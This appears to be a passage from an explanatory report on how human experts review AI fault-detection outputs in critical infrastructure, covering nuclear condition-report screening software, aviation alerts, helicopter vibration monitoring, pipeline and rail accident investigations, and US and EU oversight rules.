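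If a second person checked the rejected alarms first, the share of real faults among them would fall to about 4%. To choose which labels to check, Szklarzewski and colleagues ran 19 models on training photographs labelled as good, and marked for expert review any that at least six models flagged as abnormal. Similarly, if most of a plant's ensemble still scores a rejected alarm as a fault, the plant could keep that alarm out of the training data until someone has inspected the machine again.

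## How referral to experts has worked in critical infrastructure

No field trial of the method in critical infrastructure appears to have been published. Such a trial would have staff at a working power plant, grid, pipeline or railway inspect the "normal" verdicts on which an ensemble's models disagreed most, and researchers would count the faults they found. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) worked with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control, and note in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that real-world examples of AI systems and operators learning from each other remain limited. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* (February 2026) reports that AI fault detection on power grids has reached pilot projects and some utilities' own systems, but that commercial use is still limited. The laboratory expects the technology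 to serve mainly as an aid to operators for its first few years.

The closest records of this kind of referral come from nuclear plants, where software selects which written problem reports staff need to screen, and from aviation, where engineers act on predictive alerts. Accident investigations also show how people respond to alarms.

### Sorting problem reports at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must promptly identify and correct anything that could affect safety or quality. Staff write a condition report for each problem they notice, from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe operating condition, and a team from several departments screens the reports. A typical plant may receive 10,000 or more a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023) from NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association.

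Screening reports takes a lot of labour. The Electric Power Research Institute's guide *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes a plant with about 9,000 reports a year. A committee of five or six people met four times a week to screen them, with input from 20 to 30 others. This cost $1.01 million a year, or about $112 per report. *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of screening at $1.53 million per reactor per year and estimates that AI could save 57.6% of it. That saving is a forecast based on estimates of how long each step takes, not a field result.

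The software reads a condition report's text and predicts, among other things, how serious the problem is. If the prediction's confidence is high enough, the report skips the screening committee. This is a form of deferral, but it differs from the Berkeley method in three ways. The software only receives problems that somebody has already noticed and written down. Doubt usually means low confidence in the prediction rather than disagreement within an ensemble. Finally, people review condition reports by default, whereas the Berkeley method sends them a "normal" sensor verdict only when the ensemble's members disagree.

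### How confidence decides the route

EPRI's guide, which the software vendor Nuclearn wrote, sets the confidence cut-off by cost. In its example, the plant saves $100 when the software handles a report correctly and loses $2,400 when it handles one wrongly. The two balance at a confidence c for which

c × 100 = (1 − c) × 2,400

c = 2,400 / (2,400 + 100) = 96%

If the plant also automated 100 reports with 95% confidence, it would save $9,500 on the 95 correct ones and lose $12,000 on the other five. This is nearly the same as the break-even rule for technicians' visits. (In this calculation, EPRI uses "false negative" for a report that people screened although the software would have handled it correctly. That wastes labour but doesn't hide a fault.)

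EPRI advises plants to start with a much stricter cut-off, because confidence values are almost always inaccurate in practice. But an overfitted model gives confidence values near 0% or 100% even for some of its wrong answers, and a strict cut-off gives little protection against those errors.

The guide therefore recommends several safeguards that do not depend on the software's confidence. Some reports, such as those about safety culture, should always go to people. So should reports that contain something absent from the training data, such as a new equipment number. Staff should also screen a random sample of the reports that the software would have handled alone, without knowing which ones are in the sample. This measures the software's accuracy and provides new training data. The reports it handles alone can't serve either purpose, because their labels are only its predictions.

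The software is also more likely to make at least one error as it fills in more fields. If it gets each field right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all of three fields right 86% of the time, but all of ten fields right only 60% of the time.

### A combined model at Exelon

The closest nuclear example to an ensemble comes from Exelon, then the largest operator of US nuclear plants. *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021) presents a system that combines a neural network with a statistical model of the words in each report to estimate the probability that the report describes a significant problem. That probability determines who sees the report.

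| Probability of a significant problem | Route |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | No further review |
| 50% to 80% | A system engineer |
| Above 80% | A committee |

A report with a 45% probability falls in the lowest band and gets no further review, although nearly half of such reports would be significant if the probabilities were accurate. The Berkeley method would instead put those reports at the top of its list.

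Exelon's team measured errors on test data. The last two rows below are calculated from its rounded percentages.

| | Neural network alone | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Real issues missed | 6% | 2% |
| Flagged reports that were false alarms | 3% | 20% |
| Misses per 1,000 real issues | 60 | 20 |
| False alarms per 1,000 real issues | 29 | 245 |

The combined model caught 40 more issues per 1,000 but raised 216 more false alarms, or about five for each extra issue. At $112 per report, screening each extra issue and its false alarms would cost about $700. That would be worthwhile if a miss cost $2,400, as in EPRI's example. But the improvement may not have come from combining the models, because lowering the neural network's own cut-off would also have caught more issues and raised more false alarms.

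Alvey and colleagues warn against judging such models by overall accuracy. Only 0.1% to 0.2% of the reports described conditions adverse to quality, so a model that flagged nothing would be about 99.8% accurate.

Their slides also show that models trained on one utility's reports scored lower on another's. The first utility's model scored 84% on its own utility's data and 77% on the second's, while the second utility's model scored 90% on its own utility's data and 75% on the first's. A model trained on both did at least as well as each local model. The comparison used Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE* software, which gives a confidence score for whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality. A plant that adopts another plant's model would need to check those scores on its own reports before choosing a cut-off.

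### Results reported by utilities

EPRI surveyed eight anonymous utilities. Three did not reply and had published nothing, and the results from three others show how much practice varied.

| Utility | Reported accuracy | Use of the software |
|---|---|---|
| D | 96.9% on priority, 83.1% on severity, 80.0% on both together | Recommendations to the screening committee |
| E | About 79% in testing | None, because the accuracy was too low |
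| G | 100% on severity, for reports handled automatically | About 20% of reports skip the committee |

EPRI estimates from experience that people are right 95% to 99% of the time on most screening decisions. If their errors on the two fields were independent, they would get both right 90% to 98% of the time, well above Utility D's 80%.

Utility D's savings also look overstated. EPRI reports that the software cut the cost of screening from $112 to about $13 per report. At $13 each, screening 9,000 reports a year would cost $117,000, which is less than the software's $125,000 annual fee. The $13 figure therefore leaves out the cost of the people who still review the recommendations.

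Utility G has the best record of letting software act alone. It receives about 20,000 reports a year. From autumn 2019 to summer 2021, the software only made recommendations. The utility then let about 10% of reports skip the committee, and later raised this to 20%, or roughly 4,000 a year. These reports still went to a management review, where people could still catch errors.

EPRI does not explain how Utility G measured its 100% accuracy, and it found no specific quality-control methods in any of the utilities' projects. Even if staff checked 300 of the automated reports at random and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 40 reports a year. The 100% figure would be impressive if correct. About 2% of reports in the industry's data have a serious label, so labelling 4,000 random reports "not serious" would produce about 80 errors.

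Use of such software has since spread. Power Magazine's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes* reproduces a March 2026 chart in which about 80% of North American nuclear operators use it. The chart comes from Nuclearn, which sells the software and wrote EPRI's guide. The chart counts operators that use some form of automation and doesn't show how many reports skip human screening or how many of those are wrong.

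Some nuclear work is closer to fault detection from sensor data. Automated analysis already helps inspectors examine steam-generator tubes with eddy currents, which reveal flaws in metal, according to *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, from two US national laboratories. Walker and colleagues' display diagnoses faults in a plant's cooling-water pumps, but their published results do not include faults that staff found in service.

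### False alerts in aviation

Airlines use predictive maintenance to replace parts before they fail, but a false alert can lead to an unnecessary inspection. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that maintenance companies are changing their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice warn in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025) that operators may tire of alerts and stop trusting them if nobody retires the ones that are no longer useful, though they give no measurements of this effect.

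One example is a valve that controls cooling air on the Boeing 737 MAX. A seal inside it tended to tear, so Boeing built an alert for the early signs. The first version used full flight recordings, which took a day or two to arrive and process, so Boeing added a version that runs on board and warns immediately. The supplier then modified the valve to reduce the tearing, which made the alert obsolete on every aircraft with the new part. Boeing is suppressing the alert for airlines that report the change, but replacing the valves has already taken many years. An ensemble trained on the old valve would have the same problem, because engineers would need to know which version each aircraft has.

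Boeing's engineers suggest a low-effort way to find poor alerts among thousands. They count an alert as good if operators usually accept it and act on it, and as poor if operators usually reject it or let it expire. After ruling out other causes, such as missing data or a shortage of spare parts, engineers examine the poorest alerts in detail.

This measure would undervalue a list of uncertain negatives. In the earlier example, only 7.5% of the cases on the list were faults, so technicians would reject more than nine in ten, yet the visits still saved the plant $21,600. A plant should judge the list by the value of the faults technicians find.

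### Vibration monitoring on helicopters

Helicopters that serve North Sea oil platforms carry sensors that record vibration from the gearbox and rotors. Conventional monitoring raises an alert when one measurement crosses a fixed limit. In a programme for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, GE Aviation and the operator Bristow Helicopters tested software that looks for unusual combinations of measurements. They ran it on Super Puma helicopters in service, and Bristow's engineers investigated the results.

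The trial supported adding anomaly detection to fixed limits. It also showed why engineers have to interpret the results, since a faulty sensor can look as unusual as a damaged gear. The team had to train the software on records from working helicopters, some of which might have had unrecognised faults. The trial is closer to the Berkeley method than the nuclear examples are, because software analysed the sensor readings and people investigated the suspicious ones. But the software measured how unusual a reading was, not how much several classifiers disagreed, and it did not rank "normal" verdicts within a review budget.

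In April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter crashed off Scotland after a gear in its main gearbox broke up, killing all 16 people on board. A week earlier, a magnetic detector in the gearbox had caught a metal particle. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, maintenance staff did not recognise it as a sign that the gear was failing, and the existing monitoring gave no further warning. A review list drawn from the same monitoring data would probably not have given them a second chance to catch the fault.

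### The Marshall pipeline rupture

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates pipeline and railway accidents. Two of its investigations concern conventional alarms, so they are evidence of how people respond to warnings but not of how well an ensemble chooses cases to refer to experts.

On July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan, while operators in Edmonton were shutting it down as planned. Leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, raised alarms. A planned shutdown can leave a gap in the column of oil, which produces readings similar to those from a leak. The control-room staff decided that such a gap had caused the alarms, and a leak-detection specialist they consulted agreed.

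Enbridge's staff restarted the pipeline twice the next morning. More alarms followed, and the staff kept to their explanation. The company's rules required them to stop pumping if they could not resolve such a problem within ten minutes, but they pumped for longer. More than 17 hours after the rupture, a worker from a local gas company called to report oil on the ground.

The board estimated the spill at about 843,000 gallons and found that 81% of it came from the two restarts. Without them, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons.

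The software detected the leak, and the alarms reached the right people in the control room, who discussed them for hours but misjudged the cause. A second opinion did not help because the specialist accepted the same innocent explanation. More alarms of the same kind did not help either. The staff needed independent evidence, such as a report from someone sent to look at the line, and a rule that kept the pipeline shut until they had it.

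An inspection tool sent through the pipe in 2005 had found the defects that later caused the rupture, but Enbridge assessed them and did not repair them. The board criticised the company's handling of known cracks and the training of its control-room staff. Enbridge had the relevant data both from the inspection and in the control room, and misinterpreted it each time.

### The East Palestine derailment

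On February 3, 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated, and 38 cars derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, some of them carrying hazardous chemicals. Trackside detectors had measured the bearing's temperature three times.

| Detector | Distance from the previous detector | Bearing temperature above the surrounding air |
|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F |
| Salem | About 11 miles | 103°F |
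| East Palestine | About 19 miles | 253°F |

The company's rules required crews to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F above the surrounding air, and classed anything over 200°F above it as critical. The Salem reading was too low to alert the crew. It sent a lower-priority alert to a remote desk in Atlanta, where an analyst was responsible for such alerts, but no one there warned the crew before the train reached East Palestine. The detector there signaled the crew to stop. The engineer was already braking, but the bearing failed before the train could stop safely.

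Several steps failed here. Trackside detectors measure the outside of a bearing, which can be much cooler than the inside, and the board concluded that the Salem reading had understated the danger. The warning also went to a desk hundreds of miles away, while the only people who could stop the train knew nothing about it. How soon the analyst opened the alert mattered too, but even an analyst who opened it at once would have seen a reading 67°F below the level for stopping a train.

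How fast the bearing was warming was more alarming than the reading. It had warmed by 65°F in about 11 miles, and at that rate it would have reached the 170°F limit about 11 miles past Salem, well before the next detector. A rule based on the rise between detectors could therefore have justified stopping the train, though it would probably also have stopped some trains with sound bearings.

Time was the other constraint. Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide", which is the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time the action needs. For a slow refrigerant leak, that may be weeks away, so a doubtful reading can wait in a technician's queue. For the bearing, there were minutes for the analyst to decide, the crew to be called and the train to stop. Referring such faults to an expert is useful only if all these steps can be completed in time. Otherwise, the warning should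 go straight to the crew or trigger an automatic response.

### What regulators require of human oversight

US rules mostly regulate how a company manages problems and alarms, whatever software it uses. Inspection guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, covers all of a plant's methods for identifying, prioritising, evaluating and correcting deficiencies, so it would apply to software that sorts condition reports. Inspectors are expected to judge these methods by their performance as far as possible, so a plant using such software would need evidence that serious reports still reach the right people.

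US pipeline regulations require operators to check at least once a year how much activity each controller handles, to make sure that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react to them. A similar check would suit a plant with a list of uncertain negatives, because the list can grow when operating conditions change.

On power grids, the evidence needed to approve AI software depends on what the software may do. Idaho National Laboratory finds no rule that explicitly prevents the use of AI and considers advisory alarms compatible with existing US reliability standards. Software that disconnected equipment by itself would need far more testing and evidence. Keeping a person in charge therefore makes approval easier, but the laboratory notes that human review also reduces the software's speed advantage.

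The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed duties for human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

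A fault detector would probably count as a safety component if it protects people from a gas leak, but probably not if it finds wasted energy in an office chiller. The list also leaves out oil pipelines and railways, where the two US accidents happened, although separate European product rules cover some railway equipment.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

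Even then, the Act will not require people to check a minimum share of "normal" verdicts. A company could give trained staff full authority to override its fault detector and still have nobody checking the readings it labels normal, which include any faults it missed.
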